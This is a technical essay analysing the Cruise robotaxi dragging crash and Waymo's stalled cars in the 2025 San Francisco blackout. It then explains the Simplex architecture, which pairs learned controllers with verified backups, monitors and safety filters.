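| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
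| −0.25 | The car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion and a wheel slips |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

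The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. Koopman thinks the dragging undoubtedly made them much worse.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane to avoid her completely. It concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman accepts the calculation but stresses that a computer reacting at once could have stopped in time. Earlier, while she was walking through its lane, the car had more than doubled its speed because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman criticises this too, since a slower approach would have left more room for the unexpected.

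### A correct response to the wrong collision

The decision to pull over is easier to judge. After a collision, Cruise's software considered what the car had hit, which side had made contact and how severe the impact seemed. It treated every object other than a vehicle as a vulnerable road user, so it did not matter that it had stopped recognising the pedestrian as a person. In this respect the design was better than that of Uber's car in Tempe, which erased an object's history whenever the object's label changed.

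Just before impact, the lidar sensors detected little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software wrongly located her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact.

A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. For the side impact, the software chose a milder response called an outermost lane stop, in which the car moves to the lane nearest the edge of the road. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on the stored map, so the software rejected the position and the car set off to find another. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the first error.

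Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The fallback carried out the manoeuvre its designers had specified for a side impact away from the outermost lane. The manoeuvre could have passed a test on its own, because the problem lay in the information that triggered it. As with the condenser valves at Fukushima, an action that was safe in the situation its designers expected did harm in another.

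A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The dragging ended because the left rear wheel had not turned as far as the others, and the software treated the difference as a fault in the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. The wheel-speed check worked without anyone having anticipated a trapped pedestrian, which is a good reason to include simple checks alongside more sophisticated ones.

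### Five seconds too late

Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but the car had begun moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. In later interviews, one operator recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the remote staff before moving. He suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged designers to clear the road as quickly as possible. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise concludes that the car should have waited, and adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

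The case for waiting is strong even if people are rarely trapped. The reasoning is the same as for Fukushima's valves. If driving off with someone under the car does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for a minute (an invented figure), waiting is better whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds about 0.1%. The chance is surely higher than that after any collision with a pedestrian. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

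The remote staff could also have called the emergency services, but Koopman found no indication that they or anyone else at Cruise did. A bystander made the call two minutes after the crash. When emergency crews arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still.

### The recall

Cruise took its driverless cars off the road on 26 October and recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

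Cruise described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. If its estimate is right, the chance of such an event within five million miles was between about 5% and 39%:

1 − e^(−5/100) ≈ 0.05 and 1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 0.39.

So the company could easily have driven those miles without discovering the fault. Road testing alone is a slow way to find errors in a fallback that runs only after rare events.

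Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was on 2 October. Cruise did not describe the new rule in detail. If the update only made the software better at locating an impact, a different location error could still set a car moving. A rule that kept the car still after contact with any person or unidentified object until someone had checked would not depend on locating the impact correctly. It would block lanes more often and need remote staff to be available.

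The recall dealt only with what Cruise's cars did after a collision. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, was also investigating whether the cars took enough care around pedestrians.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved after the first impact. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video, but that a poor internet connection probably disrupted it in several meetings and Cruise did not mention the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators. Cruise eventually closed its driverless taxi business.

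### Waymo's cars in the blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

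Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account to the California Public Utilities Commission in January. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote assistance rose far above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars sat at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

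The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. Waymo warns that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for an answer. The total is still large for a backup that usually responds promptly. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had refused to release the figure at a public conference three weeks earlier, claiming that it was a trade secret.

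The stationary cars got in the way of other emergency work. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the city's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. Waymo says it knows of two cars that emergency workers had to move themselves, but that count does not include every delay. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, says that one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and that dispatchers called Waymo 31 times. These details are second-hand, but they come from a review of city records, not from the company.

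Soon after the blackout, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* considered three explanations for the jams. The power cut might have disabled the wireless network, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's statements point to a backlog of requests but do not show whether it came from too few staff or from answering requests in a bad order. Smith noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others, so it may have been best to free the blocking cars first, even if others had waited longer.

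Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right for an individual car, since waiting a minute for advice at a dark intersection is a reasonable precaution, but hundreds of cars following the same rule can block a city's streets.

### A queue of 800 cars

Waymo has not published how often its cars requested help or how fast its staff answered, but an example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose 800 cars are on the road, each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes on average, and the staff can answer 30 requests a minute. A car waiting for an answer sends no other requests.

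With all 800 cars moving, 800/20 = 40 questions arrive each minute, which is 10 more than the staff can answer. The queue grows, and as it does, fewer cars are moving and fewer new questions arrive. It stops growing when the number of moving cars M satisfies

M/20 = 30, so M = 600.

The other 200 cars are waiting. Since the staff answer 30 questions a minute, each car waits 200/30, or about 6.7 minutes.

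| Each moving car asks every | Answers per minute | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | 30 | Nearly all | Very few | Very short |
| 20 minutes | 30 | 600 | 200 | 6.7 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 35 | 700 | 100 | 2.9 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 30 | 300 | 500 | 16.7 minutes |

If each car sends a question only every 200 minutes, the staff receive 4 questions a minute and can easily handle them. On such days the company might think it has too many staff. If the cars send questions independently of one another, more than 10 would arrive in only about one of every 350 minutes, so a team a third of the size would almost always be enough.

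That calculation fails in a blackout because the cars' requests for help are no longer independent. A small team can support many cars only if their problems come at different times, and an outage gives them all the same problem at once. This is a common-cause failure, even though nothing in the cars has broken.

The queue also builds quickly. In the 20-minute example, half of the eventual 200 cars are waiting after about 14 minutes, and calling in extra staff could easily take longer. The model also underestimates the problem because it leaves out traffic: stationary cars block other cars, which may then need help too.

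Having the cars send fewer questions would therefore help more than hiring a few more people. In this example, the staff would have to answer a third more questions to keep up with demand, and any added staff would need to be on duty before the outage. If each car sent a question every 30 minutes instead of every 20, demand would fall to about 27 questions a minute and the existing staff could keep up.

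### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main changes are a way to mark a region as having a blackout and an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Marking a blackout gives the cars more information about why a signal is dark, so they send fewer requests for confirmation. The alert lets the company detect a surge sooner. In December, nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of the service. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for emergency workers.

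The changes fit the problem, but they also add risk. Waymo introduced the confirmations because a car might misjudge a dark intersection, and a car that requests them less often will sometimes go when a person would have told it to wait. Whether this matters depends on how often the remote staff disagreed with the car's assessment. If they almost always approved, the checks were adding delay and little safety. Waymo doesn't give that figure in either of its accounts.

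An outage warning also covers only outages, whereas a large earthquake could damage roads, bring down the mobile network and cause cars many different problems at once. Koopman argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand proof that the companies could handle such an earthquake. The December blackout also cut power to Waymo's own facilities, so the company began sending cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m., two hours before the surge in requests.

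Cars therefore need a default action for when nobody answers, and it should depend on what the car asked. A car that has hit someone should stay still until someone answers, because moving could be disastrous. A car at a dark signal could wait, say, 30 seconds and then either cross slowly as at a four-way stop or, if its view is poor, pull over before the intersection. The second default accepts a small risk of a wrong decision to avoid almost certainly blocking traffic. Cars should also ask early, while they still have somewhere to pull over.

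### Rules for stopping and for remote help

The standard definition of a minimal risk condition does little to discourage stops like those in December. Smith has argued for years that it should include a minimum standard that a stop must meet to qualify. Under J3016, a level 4 system must handle its own fallback, while a level 3 system may rely on a person. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Classifying it that way would stop a company from describing its cars as independent of people when they are not, though it would not by itself make the car safer.

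California requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. These reports measure the problem after it has happened. The DMV was also drafting rules on the safety and responsiveness of remote drivers at the time of the blackout. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should regulate remote operations and ensure companies have backup capacity for a catastrophic failure. Waymo told the state commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for its current rulemaking. That claim is hard to accept because a car had blocked a fire truck, even if the company has since corrected the immediate cause.

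Officials have since both expanded and restricted where Waymo can operate. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes a July proposal for federal standards to keep driverless taxis from blocking emergency workers. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in August the state commission allowed the company to expand to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California. In November the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", according to *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026). Waymo linked that order to its cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. None of these actions included a finding about the blackout, so the public explanation of what went wrong still comes mostly from Waymo.

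The new international rules are broader. In June 2026, the UN vehicle forum voted on a UN regulation and a parallel global technical regulation. AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, notes in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the framework includes vehicles with no person available as a fallback. The UN regulation, which will be number 185, applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its drafters were still amending the fallback requirements in the final version in June.

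The regulation was not yet in force in late 2026. Countries party to the underlying 1958 agreement have six months to object, under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. The United States is not a party to the agreement, so the regulation would not bind Cruise's successors or Waymo in San Francisco.

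UN Regulation 157 gives the driver a fixed ten seconds to respond, but the new regulation relies more on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving adds that manufacturers must also have a safety management system. This approach suits driverless taxis because no single number would cover every way they might have to stop. It also depends heavily on the quality of the argument and of the people who check it. FIA describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as a definitive validation of the technology.

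A convincing safety case for a fleet would have to cover the loss of remote assistance to every car in a city at once. An operator could test this by cutting off remote help to all its cars in one district, without warning the staff, and counting how many stop in a live lane or an intersection. This would test the one layer that all the cars share, which ordinary driving almost never does. The test would annoy other drivers, and at a quiet hour it would not reproduce the congestion of a real blackout, so the operator would also need to simulate heavy traffic.

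## The Simplex architecture: a learned controller with a verified backup

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified backup. A monitor lets the complex controller run the system, but switches to the backup before the system reaches a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe. The complex controller can be a neural network, because the safety argument does not depend on what the network does. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system, which is in service, works similarly, with a pilot in place of the complex controller.

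### From factory upgrades to learned controllers

Simplex began as a way to change industrial and military software while it was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory where a better process had worked in a pilot plant but never reached the production line. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

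The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. This guards against a broken computer but not against a design error, because every copy has the same error. It also makes upgrades awkward, because the old copies outvote the new ones until engineers have upgraded a majority, and from then on a bug in the new version makes the system fail.

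Sha and colleagues proposed using controllers that could behave differently as long as they all met the same safety requirements. They compared this to an airliner's pressurised cabin and oxygen masks, which work differently but both keep the passengers alive. In their demonstration, a personal computer kept a pendulum balanced while audience members rewrote its control software and inserted any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the control but not make it worse. Letting the audience choose the bugs is a good way to find unexpected faults, although Sha and colleagues do not say how many bugs people tried.

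In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final answer is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

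Commands to a physical system are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the right one. But it may be possible to tell whether the system could still recover after carrying it out. Sha would reject a command that might lead to instability and allow any other without proof that it is right.

He applies the same reasoning to people. A hospital pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine has to be safe however often they press it. This is the reverse of the arrangement in Uber's test car in Tempe, which relied on a person to protect against the machine's mistakes.

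This approach suits learned controllers because engineers can seldom prove much about them directly. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that formal verification scales poorly to large neural networks and should focus on parts whose correct behaviour people can specify. They propose Simplex as the layer that protects the system while it runs.

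A Simplex system for a learned controller has three parts:

- The learned controller runs the system in normal operation. It needs no safety proof.
- The backup controller is simpler and usually performs less well, but engineers have verified it or tested it thoroughly.
- The monitor checks the state of the system many times a second and decides which controller's commands reach the motors.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of a similar pairing without machine learning. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years.

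### The switching rule

The recoverable region contains every state from which the backup can keep the system safe. The learned controller may act only if the system will stay inside that region whatever the controller does before the next check. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

When the system is inside the region at one check, there are two cases. If the monitor lets the learned controller continue, the system will still be inside at the next check, where the same reasoning applies. If the monitor blocks the learned controller, the backup takes over from a state it can handle. Both cases hold regardless of how the learned controller works.

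Take a robot driving towards a wall at v = 2 m/s. The learned controller could accelerate at up to a = 1 m/s², the backup can brake at b = 2 m/s², and up to τ = 0.2 s may pass before the brakes act. In the worst case, the robot accelerates throughout the delay and then has to stop from its higher speed. The distance it needs is

vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b) = 0.40 + 0.02 + 1.21 = 1.63 m.

The monitor must therefore switch to the backup before the robot has less than 1.63 m left.

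If the backup were a person who took 1.5 s to react, the same formula would give 7.19 m. Even a stationary robot would need about 1.69 m of free space to start safely, because it might accelerate for 1.5 s before the person braked. The brakes are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the delay.

The monitor can be less cautious if it checks the command the learned controller has proposed instead of the worst possible one. If the controller proposes a steady speed, the robot needs only 0.40 + 1.00 = 1.40 m. This works only if the learned controller cannot change its command before the next check. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses this version.

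### Finding the recoverable region

For the robot and the wall, the recoverable region is every state in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2b), which is 1 m at 2 m/s. The other 0.63 m in the first calculation allows for the delay. Most real systems have more variables and no such simple formula.

One method uses a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it keeps falling while the backup is in control. If V is below some value c when the backup takes over, it therefore stays below c. Engineers choose the largest c for which every state with V below c is safe, and the backup can recover from all of those states.

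The usual choice is V = xᵀPx, where x lists the system's deviations from its target and P is a matrix of weights. If the system under the backup follows the linear equation ẋ = Ax, engineers can pick a positive-definite matrix Q and solve

AᵀP + PA = −Q.

V then falls at the rate xᵀQx. For a nonlinear system, the same P gives only a candidate Lyapunov function, and engineers have to check that V falls throughout the region.

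The states with V below c form an ellipsoid, which may fit the true recoverable region badly. If the true region were a square, the largest ellipse inside it would cover 79% of the area. With four variables instead of two, the largest ellipsoid inside a hypercube would fill only 31% of the volume. This shows why the method can become very conservative as the number of variables grows, although real recoverable regions are not boxes.

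Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, a related kind of proof. A barrier function separates two sets of states so that the system cannot cross from the safe set to the other while the backup is in control. Unlike a Lyapunov function, it does not have to guarantee that the system settles at a target.

Reachability analysis follows the system's possible paths instead. Jäger and colleagues use it to extend a small ellipsoid in which they have already shown that the backup settles:

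1. They take a block of states and a range of conditions, such as how sharply the path curves.
2. They compute an outer bound on everywhere the backup could take the system from that block over 3.5 seconds.
3. If the bound stays within the safety limits and at some point lies entirely inside the ellipsoid, they add the block to the recoverable region.
4. If not, they split the block and try the pieces, down to a minimum size. They leave out any piece that still fails.

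The result can have an irregular shape, so it can cover more of the true region than an ellipsoid. It is still conservative, because each simple shape drawn around a curved set of states includes some that the system could never reach, and this excess builds up over time. The computation took about 100 minutes for one backup on a laptop, so it was done at design time. An analysis done while the system runs would only need to cover the present situation, but it might not finish before the next check.

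### Returning control

After the backup has brought the system to safety, the monitor must determine when to return control to the learned controller. If it does so as soon as the system is back inside the region, the learned controller might immediately push the system towards the edge again. Control could then switch back and forth many times a second, and alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each would keep it stable alone.

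The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for taking control and returning it. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), the system switches to the backup when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control only when it has fallen below 0.1. Because xᵀPx grows with the square of the deviation, the deviation must shrink to about a third of its value at the boundary.

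Jäger and colleagues return control to the learned controller once the state is inside the small ellipsoid. They also tried shrinking the ellipsoid by lowering its threshold to 90% and 80% of the original value, but this made no systematic difference in simulation. They think the recoverable region already extended well beyond the ellipsoid, leaving enough of a gap without the extra margin.

Hysteresis slows repeated switching but does not end it if the learned controller has a lasting fault. A designer could count the interventions and leave the backup in control after, say, three in a minute. On the rover that Nesti and colleagues built, a person has to acknowledge a safety stop before the learned controller can drive again. It is reasonable to give a person this job because they have plenty of time while the rover is stopped. But in a large fleet, such requests could pile up as Waymo's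 did.

### Safety filters and shields

A Simplex monitor temporarily replaces the learned controller, whereas a safety filter changes each of the controller's commands as little as possible. If the controller proposes u₀, the filter looks for the command u that minimises |u − u₀|² while keeping the system recoverable.

Suppose the robot is 1.5 m from the wall at 2 m/s and the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². A Simplex monitor would switch to full braking, because the robot would need 1.63 m to stop if it followed that command. A filter would reduce the acceleration to about 0.45 m/s², the highest value that still lets the robot stop in time. But 0.2 seconds later the robot would be at the edge of the recoverable region and would have to brake fully. The filter preserves more of the learned controller's behaviour, but it can use up the whole safety margin before it brakes.

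Jäger and colleagues list several other problems with filters. Small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the correction on and off rapidly. Engineers call this chattering, and it wears out motors. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which is easy for some systems, but for others the solver may run late or find no permitted command. A filter therefore needs a default for those cases, and a verified backup controller would be a natural choice.

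Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, as the Guardrails system did on the X-62A. Blending is smoother but harder to prove safe, because the two commands can cancel each other. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, an equal blend sends the vehicle straight into the obstacle.

Shields come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. According to *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, shields monitor or correct actions to enforce rules about what may happen over time.

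The rules in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) are formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the robot always reaches a charger before its battery runs out". A shield for a warehouse robot could block any move that would leave too little charge to reach the nearest charger and let the robot choose among the remaining moves.

A shield can also protect the machine during training, when the program tries many bad actions. But the program gets no data on the results of blocked actions, so it may not learn to avoid them. Engineers then have to keep the shield in place after training, or penalise the program whenever the shield intervenes.

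| Method | Response to an unsafe command | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The backup takes over until the system has recovered | Abrupt switches, often earlier than necessary |
| Safety filter | The filter substitutes the nearest safe command | Solving the problem in time; chattering |
| Blending | The system mixes in more of the backup's command | Proving that every mixture is safe |
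| Shield | The shield blocks or corrects the action | Writing rules and a model that cover every danger |

### Isolating the backup: a pendulum and a rover

The backup is useless if a fault in the learned software can also stop it. Sha and colleagues' original design put the two in separate areas of memory and let the learned software send commands to the machine only through the safety unit. The design could also give the safety unit priority on the processor, so that a runaway program could not use up the processing time that unit needed.

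Nesti and colleagues built a modern version on a single chip. A hypervisor, a small program that divides one computer into several virtual ones, isolated the monitor and backup from the neural network, which ran under Linux. The protected side read the safety sensors, sent the measurements to the network and received a proposed command in return. Only the protected side could drive the motors.

The first test used a pendulum standing upright on the end of a rotating arm. The learned controller was a small neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, and the backup was a standard linear controller. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and also switched to the backup if the network's command did not arrive in time. In the reported run, someone pushed the pendulum, the network let it drift towards instability, and the backup brought it back before the network resumed control.

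To check the ellipsoid, the researchers simulated states along its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The backup recovered from every state they simulated. But they checked only the present state, not the predicted next one, because processor time was limited and the ellipsoid was already very conservative. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires checking the predicted state too. Their experiments never showed a problem, which is reassuring for this pendulum but does not provide that guarantee.

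The second test used a rover in a corridor about 20 metres long. The learned controller chose the rover's speed and direction, and the monitor used lidar distances to define three zones around it. The backup limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone, and stopped the rover in the inner zone. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it began to stop within 100 milliseconds.

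The researchers also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands, to a maximum of 2 m/s. The rover swerved more but reached the end of the corridor, and the backup limited its speed several times. This is a fair test of a corrupted command, but it doesn't test the isolation, because the researchers changed the output through a channel built for the purpose, whereas a real attacker would try to break through the hypervisor.

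The frontal zones also stopped the rover when it was travelling at its top speed of about 3 m/s. The researchers made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They considered the smaller zones sufficient at the network's normal maximum of 1 m/s, so protection at the sides still depended partly on the learned controller's speed limit.

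Isolation made the system considerably harder to build. The team had to divide the ports, processor cores and sensors between the two sides, and the rover's protected side needed two cores. Both sides still shared a chip, so a power failure or hardware fault could disable the network and the backup together. On the rover, the two sides also shared the lidar.

### Several backups on a delivery robot

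Jäger and colleagues tested a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. It had two backup controllers, both of which steered towards a point further along the path. The slow backup, designed for 1 m/s, could recover from more states than the fast one, designed for 1.5 m/s, but took longer to do so. The monitor let the learned controller continue if either backup could rescue the robot, and it could switch from the slow backup to the fast one during a recovery.

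In the first simulations, the robot behaved exactly as the model predicted. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times, reversing the main controller's steering for three seconds in each run. Predicting one step of 0.05 seconds ahead was enough, with a largest deviation of 0.98 m. Using both backups brought a modest gain, letting the robot drift an average of 0.44 m from the path before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 m for the slow backup alone and 0.39 m for the fast one.

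They added wheel slip and sensor noise to the simulation, then repeated the fault on the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation in each case.

| Prediction time | Simulation with slip, either backup alone | Real robot, slow backup | Real robot, fast backup | Real robot, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
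| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The one-step check was sufficient in theory, but it let the real robot stray more than 11 metres. A longer prediction projects the present command further ahead, so the monitor intervenes earlier and leaves room for errors in the model. With a 0.5-second prediction, each backup stayed within the limit when used alone, but the two together exceeded it three times in 43 interventions, when the system switched directly to the fast backup.

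At 0.75 seconds, there were no violations in 70 interventions across all the set-ups. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the F-16, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 4%, assuming the interventions were independent and equally difficult.

The last experiment used a neural network trained to imitate recordings of a person driving the robot. With a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path in three runs on an urban test track. The backup intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, excluding activations at the start and end caused by breaks in the planned path. This suggests that the monitor interfered little with a competent network. It is weaker evidence that the monitor protects against a bad one, because the researchers did not report fault tests at 0.6 seconds, and the shorter setting of 0.5 seconds had failed.

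### What the guarantee assumes

The proof behind Simplex holds only if its assumptions about the world are true. The first is that the model describes the system accurately. If the floor is wet and the robot approaching the wall can brake at only 1 m/s² instead of 2, the monitor will still allow it to come within 1.63 m of the wall. The robot may travel 0.42 m of that during the delay, and it will then hit the wall at about 1.6 m/s, even though the monitor followed its rule correctly. Designers can use a pessimistic braking figure, but they have to know how slippery the floor can get.

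The monitor also depends on measurements of the system's state. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the designer can add 10 centimetres to the margin. No margin helps if the sensor misses a glass door, and monitors for perception have to handle such failures separately. Cruise's car is an example of a fallback that did harm after the software located a person wrongly.

Jäger and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when their monitor estimated how sharply the path curved. Averaging over many points could hide a sharp bend, while using only a few made the estimate sensitive to noise and caused false alarms. They used many points on the real robot, accepting some risk of missing a sharp bend.

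Timing is easy to overlook because average delays are small. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum tests, the longest recorded round trip through the neural network took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period. Their 10,000 measurements are equivalent to only about 40 seconds of operation, so longer delays may well occur. A late network is not dangerous in itself because the monitor can switch to the backup, but a delay in the monitor or backup is dangerous. Those two ran on a processor core of their own, where their steps took only a few microseconds each.

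The delivery robot's monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average over 81,749 decisions. Its slowest decision took 4.13 milliseconds, nearly 150 times the average but less than a tenth of the robot's 50-millisecond period. Jäger and colleagues say that the gap between the average and the worst case needs a formal analysis. Their robot had a fairly powerful Intel processor, so the monitor might take longer on a less powerful one.

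The backup and the monitor must be correct. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* requires both a verified safety controller and a verified monitor.

In *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), every part of the system except the complex controller needs proof. A second copy of the learned controller would be a poor backup, because both copies would probably make the same mistake. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear controls is software faults shared by all identical copies. The established defence is to use different designs, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also gives avoiding shared faults as the reason for combining different algorithms or sensors.

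Two complicated controllers may both be unreliable, even if different teams built them. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of Sha's original argument, Foo says that reliability depends less on how diverse the parts are than on having a simple, reliable core.

A verified backup can also develop a latent fault after installation, for example in a cable or brake it seldom uses. A proof test should therefore let the backup control the real machine, not just confirm that its program is running. Partial tests did not reveal the miswired valve on the Deepwater Horizon.

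Finally, the backup needs somewhere safe to take the system. The rover can stop and stay still, and having such a safe state makes the proof much simpler. A pendulum that has to stay upright has no such state, so its backup must keep balancing it for as long as the learned controller is out of action. An aircraft in flight has the same problem. Designers have to show that the backup can fly the aircraft until someone takes over or it can land, which is much harder than showing that the backup can pull out of a dive.

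### The cost of caution

A recoverable region that is too small makes the monitor intervene when nothing is wrong. If a delivery robot keeps braking on a crowded pavement, it delivers parcels late and gets in people's way. Its owner might then switch the monitor off, so a region that is too small can reduce safety as well as performance.

Halving the robot's delay to 0.1 seconds reduces the distance it needs from 1.63 m to about 1.31 m, but faster checks can't reduce it below the 1 m needed for braking. A stronger backup can shorten the braking distance itself. With the original delay and brakes that manage 3 m/s², the total falls to about 1.23 m.

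Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, apply this idea more generally. They design the backup for the largest possible recoverable region, whereas ordinary methods often take an existing backup and work out what it can recover from. Adhikary and Dey also set a deadline for recovery, since a proof of eventual recovery is of little use if it takes too long.

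The deadline sets how quickly the Lyapunov function V has to fall. If deviations must shrink by a factor of e^(−γ) at each step, V must fall by at least a fraction 1 − e^(−2γ), because it depends on the square of the deviation. For example, to reduce a deviation to 2% within 50 steps, γ has to be about 0.078, so V must fall by about 14.5% at each step. A faster recovery usually needs stronger commands, and motors have limits, so a tight deadline may shrink the region that the design is meant to enlarge. The method also relies on a linear approximation around one operating point, which may become inaccurate far from it.

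The region can also depend on the situation. Jäger and colleagues include only the path curvatures that the robot will encounter during a possible recovery, rather than every curvature it might ever encounter. This enlarges the region on gentle paths without requiring a long calculation while the robot is moving. The method works only if the monitor has data on the path ahead, and a sudden change of route can invalidate the result. On the real robot, replanning the path once caused a brief false alarm.

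Neural Simplex is a variant for neural controllers. According to *Synergistic Simplex*, it passes limited information from the safe controller to the learned one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. As long as information flows only in that direction, a fault in the learned software has no obvious way to reach the backup.

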